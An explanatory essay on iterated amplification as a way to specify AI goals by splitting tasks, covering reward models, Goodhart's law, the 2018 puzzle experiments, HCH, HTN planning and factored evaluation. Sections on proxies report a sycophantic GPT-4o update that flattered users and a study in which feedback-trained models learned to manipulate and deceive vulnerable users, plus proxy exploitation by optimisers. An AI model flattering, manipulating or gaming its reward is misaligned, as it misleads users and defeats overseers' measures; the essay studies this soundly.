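# Specifying goals by splitting tasks into parts instead of by labels or reward functions, and when this helps

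## Why some tasks have neither labels nor a reward function

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too large for any one person to carry out or judge. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in October 2018. They claimed that a person can specify such a task by showing the system how to break it into simpler parts, without supplying correct answers to the whole task or writing a rule that scores the results. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gave the technical account, and OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained the idea in plain words. At that point, the researchers had tried the method only on small algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program standing in for the person.

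A machine-learning system starts with more or less random behaviour and improves by adjusting itself to feedback. This feedback, called the training signal, is any information about how well the system is doing, such as a correct answer or a score. Textbook problems include the signal, so researchers can usually ignore where it comes from. For example, a system might learn from a million photographs that already have captions. But as OpenAI pointed out, in reality the signal "has to come from somewhere", and in this example someone had to write the captions. If nobody can produce a signal, the system can't learn the task, and if the signal is wrong, the system may learn something nobody intended.

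### Labels, reward functions and reward models

A label is a correct answer that someone supplies for one training example. For instance, a picture of a handwritten 7 has the label "7". In supervised learning, training adjusts the system until its outputs match these labels.

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains a system to score highly on it. For the board game Go, the rule can be as simple as one point for a win and none for a loss. Training makes the system more likely to repeat what led to wins, so nobody has to know the right move at each turn.

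Often nobody can write the rule down. There is no formula for a helpful reply from a chatbot, although most people can read two replies and say which one they prefer. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them: a learned predictor of human judgments that then serves as the reward function. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the technique, sets out the usual recipe. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and the scores of two replies A and B imply a probability that a judge will prefer A:

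P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The predicted probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead for A means the judge has about an 88% chance of choosing A. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each recorded choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so it is small (0.13) when the preferred reply leads by two points and large (2.13) when it trails by two. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of replies without a person reading them.

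A reward model is limited by what its judges can evaluate. It can extend their judgments to new cases, but if they can't tell a good performance from a bad one, it can learn very little from their choices.

### Where a signal can come from

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by what is able to produce the signal, and give an example for each combination.

| | An algorithm can produce the signal | A person can produce it | Neither can |
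|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The tasks in the first column are easy to specify because a few lines of code can count the score in Go or check whether a list of numbers is in order. The tasks in the second column need a person. No formula captures good driving, but a person can drive for the system to imitate, or watch the system drive and rate it. In 2018 most practical machine learning used scripted rewards or human labels, and researchers were only beginning to explore rewards that came from people.

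The last column holds the tasks that Christiano and colleagues call "beyond human scale". No single person can perform such a task or understand enough of what is going on to judge how well someone else performs it. Besides transit design, their examples include economic policy, frontier scientific research, and the security of a large computer network.

A task is beyond human scale only if a single person can neither perform it nor judge the results unaided. Someone who can't play the violin can still hear which of two recordings is out of tune, so violin playing is not beyond human scale for that listener, who could supply ratings. When people can't perform a task, they can't supply labels or demonstrations. When they also can't judge it, they can't supply ratings, which rules out any reward model that learns from unaided judgments. The definition is limited to a single person because many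 people working together can do some of these tasks, such as building a city's transit system or defending a company's network, even though none of them has the whole thing in view.

Developers could train a system to imitate people's opinions of a transit plan. Christiano and colleagues set this option aside because those opinions may be very far from the best available. The system would learn to reproduce a person's overall impression of a plan, even where that person had overlooked something.

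Long-term results arrive too slowly to train on, although they are a real training signal and a more reliable one than first impressions. Examples are how a city is doing ten years after it builds a transit system, or how much an economy has grown several years after it adopts a policy. Christiano and colleagues estimate that new data points for transit systems would arrive only after a ten-year delay. In their own experiments, ordinary supervised learning used tens of millions of examples to master puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A system early in its training also makes mostly bad proposals, and no city would build several thousand bad transit systems to provide it with training data.

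### Proxies and Goodhart's law

People instead use a proxy, which is a quantity that is easy to measure and tends to rise and fall with the thing they care about.

Poudel and Li (2025), in *Learning to Design City-scale Transit Routes*, used reinforcement learning to lay out bus routes for Bloomington, Indiana. Part of the reward came from the shape of the network as it grew, and part from a simulation of the finished network. Assuming that many residents take the bus, the learned routes had service rates 25.6% higher than the city's real network and waiting times 30.9% shorter. So an algorithm can produce a signal for designing a transit system, if one accepts the simulator's measures of a good one. But Christiano and colleagues' list of what a person comparing two designs would want to know also includes disruption during construction, effects on the landscape, social consequences, and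 how to weigh costs now against costs later. A network with shorter simulated waiting times may well be better on balance, but waiting times alone can't establish that.

A rough proxy does little harm when people use it only for monitoring, but it causes trouble when a system optimises it hard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Behaviour can score well because it is good or because it exploits a gap between the score and the goal. Light optimisation mostly finds good behaviour. A strong optimiser searches much further, and it will end up exploiting the gap if doing so scores higher than real improvement.

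Typically, according to Lambert, performance on the true goal improves for a while and then gets worse, while the proxy score keeps rising. This differs from overfitting, in which a system memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the system's score improves on new examples too, but the score measures the wrong thing.

In a post on measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI estimated that reinforcement learning in its summarisation work could typically move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before the true objective began to fall. (A nat is a unit of distance between two probability distributions.) Moving that far by selection alone would mean drawing around 60,000 answers and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. This leaves considerable room for useful optimisation, but a proxy that looks fine under light optimisation may not have been tested at all.

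In 2018, Christiano and colleagues used user satisfaction as their example. User reports are easy to collect and might be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society, which is very complicated to assess. But they warned that a system that uses reinforcement learning to maximise these reports may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made it noticeably sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

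The checks before release relied partly on the same sort of proxy. OpenAI's behavioural tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and released the update. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

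This single incident had several possible causes, and OpenAI offered its diagnosis as an early assessment, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Controlled experiments give stronger evidence of the underlying problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers 9% higher in quality. A developer who trained on those ratings would push the model towards the advice that left people less willing to make up.

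The prediction about manipulation also has some support. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that this training method can produce such a strategy, and that an average over all users could easily hide it. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in real products.

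The harm from chasing approval probably depends on the task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared several versions of one assistant. When a user kept pushing back, the version instructed to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on factual questions, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions, but people found the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful. However, the deliberately flattering versions got no better ratings than the ordinary one, and the emails people wrote with help from the different versions did not differ significantly in quality. Satisfaction is a poor guide to some of what matters, but these results don't show that it is worthless.

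### Splitting the defence of a network

The 2018 proposal is to keep the real goal, rather than look for a better proxy, and split the task into pieces small enough for a person to handle. This assumes that a person can identify clear smaller components of any given piece, and can do very small instances of the task unaided.

OpenAI illustrates both with network security. The task is to defend a collection of servers and routers (the servers store data and run programs, and the routers pass traffic between machines). No one can watch all of it, or look at an automated defender's work and say whether it missed something. But a person who could never do the whole job can still say how it divides:

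- consider attacks on the servers;
- consider attacks on the routers;
- consider how those two kinds of attack might interact.

The last item is there because an intruder might combine a weakness in a router with a weakness in a server, each minor on its own. Someone who looked only at the servers, or only at the routers, could miss the combination. It has to be a separate question, and whoever answers it needs the answers to the other two.

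Each item is still far too big for one person, so the splitting continues. OpenAI does not describe the intermediate layers, but attacks on the servers might be split into attacks on each server, then into the ways of getting into that server, and then into the traces each way would leave. Eventually the questions are small enough for a person to answer, such as whether one specific line in a log file (a machine's running record of its own activity) looks suspicious. The training procedure later works back up through these layers, using answers to small questions to help answer larger ones.

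## How splitting a task produces a training signal

A person may be able to spot a suspicious line in a log file and know how to split a larger security question into parts, but they still need answers to the questions in between. In iterated amplification, the learner provides those answers. They are useless at first, but the person can answer the smallest questions without help, which teaches the learner to answer them too. From then on, the person can use the learner's help to answer slightly larger questions.

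### One person and several copies of the learner

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the learner X, a neural network that takes in a question and produces an answer. To answer a large question Q, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, gives it to a copy of X, and reads the answer. H repeats this with more subquestions, then writes an answer to Q. The researchers call this process amplification and write Amplify^H(X) for the system made up of H and several copies of X.

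Each session leaves a transcript:

(Q, Q1, A1, Q2, A2, …, Qk, Ak, A)

Q1 is the first subquestion, A1 is X's answer to it, and A is H's final answer to Q. The researchers set the number of subquestions, k, in advance. H chooses each subquestion after reading the earlier answers. In the network example, H might ask in Q1 about attacks on the servers, in Q2 about attacks on the routers, and in Q3 how the weaknesses identified in A1 and A2 could combine. H has to describe those weaknesses in Q3 because an independent copy of X answers it without having seen the earlier exchanges.

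Training X uses only the first and last entries, Q and A. X learns to answer Q with A directly, without the subquestions. This step is called distillation, which means training one model to give directly the answers that a slower composite system produces. The pair (Q, A) works like any labelled example in supervised learning, but nobody had to know the right answer to Q beforehand, and nobody graded A. H only had to ask sensible subquestions and combine the answers.

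As X improves, it becomes a better assistant to H, so the next round of amplification produces better answers, and distilling those answers into X improves it again. X has something to learn from as long as H with several copies of X does better than one copy of X alone.

### A stand-in for the person

People are slow and the learner needs a vast number of examples, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H', to imitate H. Given a question and any subquestions and answers so far, H' predicts H's next step, which is either another subquestion or the final answer. H' can then replace H, and the composite Amplify^H'(X) can produce training examples without a person.

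H' should need far fewer examples than X, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But X's answers are mostly nonsense early in training, so the early transcripts contain few examples of what H does with a good answer. The researchers therefore have to keep collecting transcripts as X improves.

Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with the help of the current X, and the system stores the full transcripts.
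2. H' trains on those transcripts, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H' and X together answer many more sampled questions, and the system stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on the stored questions and answers.

X helps produce its own training examples, so its training targets change whenever it improves, which could easily make training unstable. In the third process, the researchers therefore used a running average of X over about 1,000 rounds of training instead of its latest version. Early trials suggested that this made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow training down.

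### Working out a 13th power

One of the 2018 puzzles, finding a power of a permutation, is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. An example is σ = (1 2 3 4 5)(6 7 8), where each bracket is a loop. In the first loop, 1 goes to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1. In the second, 6 goes to 7, 7 to 8 and 8 back to 6. σ^k(x) is where x ends up after k steps, and the puzzle is to find σ^13(1).

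Anyone who can see the loops can answer at once. Five steps bring 1 back to where it started, so 13 steps have the same effect as three, and the answer is 4. But H can't see the loops. H sees only the question, and can look up one step at a time. Christiano and colleagues call these look-ups primitive questions. They always return the correct answer, and X plays no part in them. For everything else H follows a rule that cuts the number of steps in half:

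- for an even power, σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x));
- for an odd power, σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x))).

Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H first asks X which number is 6 steps from 1 and gets 2. H then asks X which number is 6 steps from 2 and gets 3. Finally, H looks up one more step from 3 and gets 4.

This works only if X can already compute 6th powers. The same rule splits each 6th power into two 3rd powers. For example, σ^3(1) = 4 and σ^3(4) = 2, so σ^6(1) = 2. H can find a 3rd power without X, using three look-ups (1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4). X therefore learns lower powers before higher ones.

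| What X can already do | A new answer from H and X together | What X contributes | What H looks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reliable | σ^3(1) = 4 | Nothing | σ(1) = 2, σ(2) = 3, σ(3) = 4 |
| Powers 2 and 3 | σ^6(1) = 2 | σ^3(1) = 4, σ^3(4) = 2 | Nothing |
| Powers 2 to 7 | σ^13(1) = 4 | σ^6(1) = 2, σ^6(2) = 3 | σ(3) = 4 |
| Powers 2 to 15 | σ^26(1) = 2 | σ^13(1) = 4, σ^13(4) = 2 | Nothing |

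By the last row, X gives the 13th power of 1 directly, and H can use that answer as a building block.

If H asks an untrained X for σ^6(1), X might reply 7. H cannot tell that this is wrong and uses it to work out a worthless final answer, which X then trains on. These bad examples do no lasting harm in the puzzle, because once X has learned the lower powers, the composite starts giving correct answers to the same kind of question.

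OpenAI explained the method as a series of levels, in which people first demonstrate the smallest tasks, then split progressively larger ones. For the permutation puzzle, the researchers didn't schedule levels. They sampled powers from 2 to 63 throughout training, giving equal weight to the bands 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63. X still learns the bands in order, because the examples for each band are good only when X can handle the band below. The sampling has to cover the lower bands. If X trained only on 13th powers, it would never learn the 6th powers that H needs to ask for.

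Training draws a new random permutation each time, so X can't just memorise that the answer is 4. X receives the whole permutation as a list of facts ("1 goes to 2", "2 goes to 3") and must learn a procedure that works for any such list. H never sees the list. Christiano and colleagues hope that the same arrangement will let people supervise work on material too big to read. Their example is a question about the largest risks in carrying out a hundred-page design document. H would look at small extracts as needed and split the question until each piece depended on a few isolated facts.

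### What happens to the tree

Applying the rule all the way down to find the 13th power of 1 produces a tree of questions. One copy of H handles the original question, two handle the 6th powers and four handle the 3rd powers, for a total of seven copies and 13 look-ups. Each further doubling of the power doubles the work. Training never has to build this tree. To produce one example, the composite splits one question once, and X answers the resulting sub-questions using what it has learned, so they don't have to be split further.

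The finished X doesn't build the tree either. It answers directly from the permutation and the question, without producing any subquestions. Christiano and colleagues say that, if all goes well, X approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, but it need not work the way that team would. It could, for instance, learn to go round the loops if that is quicker than halving the power. The researchers think this freedom is important because solving the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

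The split therefore determines which answers X should give, but not how X arrives at them. So even a clear hierarchy of subquestions during training doesn't provide a clear explanation of how the finished system reasons.

### Where the goal resides

The permutation training never compares X's answers with true 13th powers, so X's only definition of a power is the one in H's rule. If H forgot the extra step for odd powers, the rule would send 1 to 3 under the 3rd power instead of to 4, and X would learn the faulty version just as readily. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, also improves by learning to imitate a slower process built on top of itself, but the winner of each game provides an outside check. Iterated amplification has no such check, so the goal is specified entirely by how H splits tasks and combines the results.

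In the permutation puzzle that goal is a matter of arithmetic. Christiano and colleagues use the comparison of two designs for a public transit system to show how a goal can also include values. They imagine H starting with three subquestions:

- How useful is each design?
- What is the total cost of each?
- What risks or other problems might each one have?

Each of these divides further. To compare usefulness, H could ask which routes or groups of users each design serves well or badly, how many people are likely to travel, and how often delays will occur. For cost, the trade-off between spending now and later depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much people care about the future.

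Suppose the answers are that the first design carries more commuters, while the second is cheaper and reaches districts where few people own a car but has a small risk of a long and expensive delay. Two sensible people could accept all of this and still choose different designs. When H picks one, that choice becomes the final answer A in a transcript. H' learns to predict such choices, and X learns from H'. Over many comparisons, X is supposed to learn how H weighs carrying more commuters against serving those districts, while also learning to forecast passenger numbers. Usually, by contrast, someone first writes down a reward function and then trains a capable system to maximise it.

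H's choice of subquestions also expresses part of the goal. If H never asks about disruption during construction, disruption will affect the final answer only if a copy of X happens to mention it. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently advanced X could help H combine the answers and even suggest subquestions, although its suggestions would then depend on what it had learned from H earlier.

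The list of subquestions can be incomplete or inefficient. A copy of X that has read some relevant answers about cost and risk should judge the designs a little better than a copy that has read only the designs, and training uses that difference. It is enough for ten copies working together to do 10% better than one. The decomposition serves as the definition of the task because the researchers have no outside measure of a good transit system. If they had one, they could skip the decomposition and let an AI search for whatever predicted the measure best.

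### The 2018 experiments

The researchers tested the method on five puzzles, using a short program in place of H. They could already compute the correct answers but withheld them from training so that they could measure how much worse the method did without them.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k steps? | Two journeys of half the length, plus one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
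| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, find the values of the variables it mentions, and combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled point, and ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
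| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, and ask how far it is from there to y | 24,000 |

The shortest-path program splits its task in a less obvious way. To find the first point on the way from x to y, it starts by querying X with that same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are neighbours of x, it queries X for the distance from each one to y and keeps the closer. This lets X improve on its current answer by comparing it with an alternative, rather than by breaking the question into smaller questions of the same kind. A useful decomposition can therefore check or revise an answer as well as divide a question.

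All the puzzles started at size 8, which meant, for example, a permutation of eight items, and grew step by step to size 64. The researchers increased the size whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The composite had produced those answers, so this threshold measured how closely X matched the composite, and some of the answers could be wrong. Ordinary supervised learning also needed this gradual increase to learn the puzzles in a reasonable time.

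For comparison, the researchers also trained X on correct answers, using ordinary supervised learning. They then tested both versions on new puzzles. A third were size 8, a third were size 64, and the rest were spread evenly between those sizes. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks and came close to the accuracy of supervised learning, with "at worst a modest slowdown". OpenAI's stated aim was to match supervised learning while using less information, and by that standard the result was a success.

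Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, or more than 400 for every call. If people had to do this work, they could manage a few thousand calls but not tens of millions of answers.

This method saves H's time but takes more computation. X still trained on an enormous number of examples, which H' and X produced together. Making one example meant running X and H' between three and ten times, and training used each example about ten times before discarding it. Producing the examples therefore took about as much computation as learning from them, so the total per question was roughly double that of supervised learning. The researchers kept the elapsed time the same by producing examples on a second machine. They also had X process each permutation or network once and reuse the result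 for many questions, which made training about ten times faster.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the saving in H's time should carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it without help. That comparison seems right, but it doesn't show how much time H would save. In the puzzles, H' had to learn a rule only a few lines long, whereas to imitate someone comparing transit systems, it would have to learn how that person interprets evidence and makes trade-offs. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need much more data, and thought that H' might have to be a high-quality language model.

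They also listed four simplifications:

- A program did the splitting. The experiments therefore shed no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or on whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that people would produce.
- The puzzles had computable answers. This made the results easy to check, but the method is meant for tasks without such answers.
- X learned by copying the composite's answers. For many important applications, the researchers suspected that the composite would instead have to supply a reward function, which X would then learn to maximise.
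- The sampled questions already covered all the subquestions that H would ask. In a realistic setting, someone would have to work out which subquestions are likely to come up and add them to the mix.

The experiments on all five puzzles show that a learner can train on answers it helped to produce, with no outside score, without getting stuck or learning to give nonsensical answers. But the programmers had guaranteed good splits before training began, and every look-up returned a correct fact.

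### Humans consulting HCH

If distillation worked perfectly, X would always give exactly the answer Amplify^H(X) would give. H would then have a machine that answers every question as H would if H could consult that same machine. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) calls this ideal HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". One can picture it as a tree of people in which the person at the top can question copies of that person, who can question further copies, and so on without limit.

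Christiano offered HCH as the best way then available to state precisely what "a human's enlightened judgment" might mean, though he acknowledged that it had many problems. HCH gives iterated amplification a fixed target. Without it, one could describe the intended result only as whatever the training happens to produce.

As a reader pointed out in the discussion under Christiano's post, the tree produces answers if each person directly answers any question that is easy enough and passes on only simpler parts of the rest. If everyone instead passed their question on unchanged, the definition would be circular and nobody would do any work. The permutation rule meets the reader's condition because the power at least halves with every split and soon reaches 2 or 3.

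When the questions don't keep getting simpler, the definition may allow more than one result. Another reader imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. A tree in which everyone receives and returns that answer would fit the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique meaning if chains of questions can go on forever, and said that ruling out the bad solutions would take work. The halving argument doesn't apply to the shortest-path program, because that program begins by repeating its own question. It relies instead on comparisons with random neighbours to steer X towards the right answer.

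One reader asked how much HCH could do if it were limited to ten levels, with each person having one day to think and ten questions to ask of the level below. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion people and three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could include pointers to other copies in their messages. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day, which is all each person has despite the large total, isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

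Real training can only approach HCH. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) notes that a learner that imitates the composite would reach HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Christiano therefore distinguished the ideal from versions built on a particular learning algorithm, which can't be more capable than the algorithm itself. He suspected that a version based on prediction would probably fall short of what its algorithm could otherwise do, while a version that used reinforcement learning to maximise the person's evaluations could probably match it.

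### The argument in four premises

Even if the training loop works, the claim that people can specify tasks beyond human scale by splitting them depends on four further premises.

1. *People can find useful splits.* For any part of the task that is too hard to do directly, H must be able to name subquestions whose answers would help. Christiano and colleagues call a close relative of this their key assumption: that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one. In support they point to human organisations, which often outperform individuals. Hubinger observes that the premise only has to hold for the trained people who supply the data, but that it would fail if some hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* left the matter to future work, and eight years later *Towards Human-AI Complementarity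 for AI Safety* (2026) still describes it as an open question which tasks divide usefully.

2. *Someone who sees only a part can do it or judge it, and the results fit back together.* Each copy of X works from the subquestion it receives, and H works from the answers that come back. If the copy that examines the routers leaves out a weakness because it seems trivial, H's later question about interactions can't bring it back. In the permutation puzzle this can't happen, because a single number is all that one part of the calculation ever needs from another.

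3. *Errors stay small as the parts multiply.* H builds on X's answers without knowing which of them are wrong, and X then learns from the result. A realistic task could involve thousands or millions of small judgments, so even a low rate of error in each could matter a great deal. In the permutation experiment, accuracy slipped only slightly from one level to the next, but there were just five levels.

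4. *The person would endorse what comes out.* Even if X matched HCH exactly, it would inherit whatever is wrong with HCH. According to Hubinger, whether HCH has the right aims is likely to depend heavily on which people are in the tree and on the policy they follow when they split questions and combine answers. The hope is that a process made up entirely of people, whose behaviour the designers can control, will remain safe. But each of those people sees only a small part of the problem, and they could carry out a harmful policy between them by accident or on purpose. Christiano also saw a tension between safety and ability: the more guarded the person is about which questions to ask and which answers to trust, the more likely the system is to reflect that person's interests, and the less it will be able to do.

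## How a demonstrated split differs from labels and rewards

A person needs different abilities to supply answers, scoring rules, judgments and decompositions. These also differ in how a learner can do well in training without doing what the person wanted.

| What the person supplies | What the person must be able to do | What the learner can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (correct answers) | Do the task | Very little: it may copy the labeller's mistakes, but it gains nothing by finding new ones |
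| A reward function (a scoring rule) | State the goal exactly | Any gap between the rule and the goal |
| Judgments of finished work, used to train a reward model | Recognise good work | Flaws the judges miss, and errors in the reward model |
| A decomposition (subquestions and a way of combining the answers) | Divide the task and do the smallest parts | Very little if it only imitates the combined answers; if it maximises a reward built from them, anything the subquestions leave out |

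The last row has two cases because an omission does more damage when X is trained to maximise a score. Suppose H never asks about construction noise when choosing between transit designs. If X imitates H's choices, it will ignore noise too, and the designs it picks will be about as noisy as H's. If X instead produces designs to maximise a reward based on H's subquestions, training will search through many designs and will favour noisy ones if noisy construction is cheaper.

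### Whether a split replaces the reward function

OpenAI presented demonstrated splits as an alternative to labelled data and reward functions. The person does supply splits instead of labels or a reward function, but the training itself still uses labels or rewards. In the 2018 experiments, the composite's answers served as X's training labels, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that many later applications would use a reward instead.

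Imitation works well when a question has one right answer. But there may be many good transit plans, and the composite of H and several helpers may find it easier to compare two drafts than to write one. X could produce the drafts and get a higher reward for the one the composite prefers. X would then be maximising a score, so Goodhart's law would apply again, even though nobody had written a scoring rule. This would differ from ordinary reward modelling only in that the score came from a divided evaluation instead of one person's overall impression.

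### Permitted splits in automated planning

Researchers in automated planning began specifying tasks by the ways they may be split into parts in the 1970s. A planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions. In the older style, named after the 1971 system STRIPS, the user describes the starting state, the available actions and the conditions that must hold at the end. Any sequence that achieves those conditions is a valid plan.

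In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the user supplies tasks and methods. Each method is one permitted way to replace a task with smaller tasks, and can include constraints, such as which task comes first or what must be true before one starts. The planner keeps replacing tasks until only directly executable actions remain, then looks for an order that satisfies the constraints. A plan is valid only if the planner can reach it this way.

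*Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) gives examples of what splitting tasks into parts adds. If the goal is to be in New York and the traveller can't drive, a STRIPS-style planner may plan for them to learn to drive, get a licence and then drive there. An HTN user can rule this out by allowing the driving method only for someone who already has a licence. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but not the task of building one. A round trip is hard to express as a goal because the traveller ends up where they started.

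In *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning*, also from 1994, the same researchers proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than STRIPS-style planning. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) explains this result by noting that a fast procedure can translate any STRIPS-style problem into an HTN problem, but no computable procedure can do the reverse.

This expressive power makes planning harder. Erol and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide, for every HTN problem, whether a valid plan exists. The question becomes decidable under some restrictions, such as requiring every method to put its tasks in a fixed order. *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* showed that it also becomes decidable if the planner may add tasks that aren't in the methods. So the undecidability depends on barring the planner from adding tasks beyond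 the user's splits.

The 1994 proof supports the idea that a set of splits can specify things that a description of the end state can't. It doesn't show that splits can specify more than reward functions, because a reward function can score the whole course of events as well as the end state. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple argument that a suitable reward function always exists in principle. If the agent is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to the set of all acceptable histories, an agent that maximises this reward will behave acceptably. But nobody can write out such a set for a transit system, so the case for splitting rests on what people can express in practice.

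An HTN planner also has to follow the splits, whereas the finished X is free to reach its answers some other way.

### Why Ought switched to splitting the evaluation

An HTN planner either follows the permitted splits or doesn't, but a neural network usually only approximates what someone demonstrated, and the demonstration alone doesn't show which deviations matter. Ought, a research non-profit that tested decomposition with human participants, raised this objection in an October 2019 update.

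Ought distinguished two ways of dividing work. In factored generation, people split a task, delegate the parts and use the results to complete it. In factored evaluation, they split the job of judging proposed solutions. Ought's example is the task of listing all the nouns in a sentence. A participant in factored generation has to return the list, while a participant in factored evaluation chooses the better of two proposed lists and can divide that choice into smaller questions, such as whether every listed word is a noun and whether any nouns are missing.

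Suppose the task is to list the nouns in "The dog chased a cat through the park", and the demonstrated answer is "dog, cat, park". One learner answers "park, cat, dog" and another "dog, cat, dark". A person can see that the reordered list is right and the other is wrong, but a letter-by-letter comparison with the demonstration rates the wrong one as closer. To train a learner that can't copy exactly, someone has to supply a measure of distance between its behaviour and the demonstration. Factored evaluation doesn't need such a measure, because its comparisons between behaviours define which is better and so provide a reward.

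The objection matters little for the 2018 puzzles. If the 13th power of 1 is 4, then 5 and 7 are equally wrong, so training X to predict the exact answer works well. The objection matters much more for a long report on a transit design. Two reports might each differ from the demonstrated one by a few words, but one uses a synonym and the other gets the cost wrong by a factor of ten.

Ought had switched its experiments from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019, and it gave three other reasons:

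- If experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them as they are, without rebuilding their abilities out of small steps. Ought particularly wanted to use machine-learning systems trained end-to-end (directly on the whole task, with no prescribed intermediate steps), as long as someone could evaluate their outputs.
- Checking is often easier than doing. It takes much less work to confirm that a completed Sudoku is correct than to complete it.
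- Factored generation needed extremely large trees of work for any task of interesting complexity. Ought could have experts answer for whole branches, and let an adversary choose which branches to expand in search of one where the decomposition failed. But that arrangement was already close to factored evaluation. (Ought's evaluation trees also grew large.)

In the argument for end-to-end experts, splitting has a much narrower role. People would need to know how to split the question of which transit system design is better, the example Christiano and colleagues had used, but not how to design a transit system piece by piece. The expert could work in whatever way it had learned, including ways no person could follow.

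Rewarding a learner with a composite's score gives it an incentive to find designs that merely look good to the composite, an incentive it wouldn't have if it imitated a careful composite instead. It is unclear whether future deployed systems should combine both kinds of splitting or use some other mechanism with the advantages of each.

### Recursive reward modelling, debate and inverse reinforcement learning

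Leike and colleagues had already proposed a similar method centred on evaluation, called recursive reward modelling, in November 2018, a month after OpenAI's proposal. People first train an agent, A1, with a reward model based on their own judgments. A1 then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, A2, which helps them judge A3, and so on.

Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, even if they couldn't write the novel. People train the assistants with reward models too.

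Leike and colleagues describe this as an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modelling instead of imitation. It relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions. A bare "yes" includes no reasoning to check, so judging it is as hard as answering the question. If the judge also asks for an explanation, checking the answer is typically easier than working it out.

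The split also has to be exhaustive. If no assistant assesses some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction that raises the scores for other aspects. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what that division leaves out.

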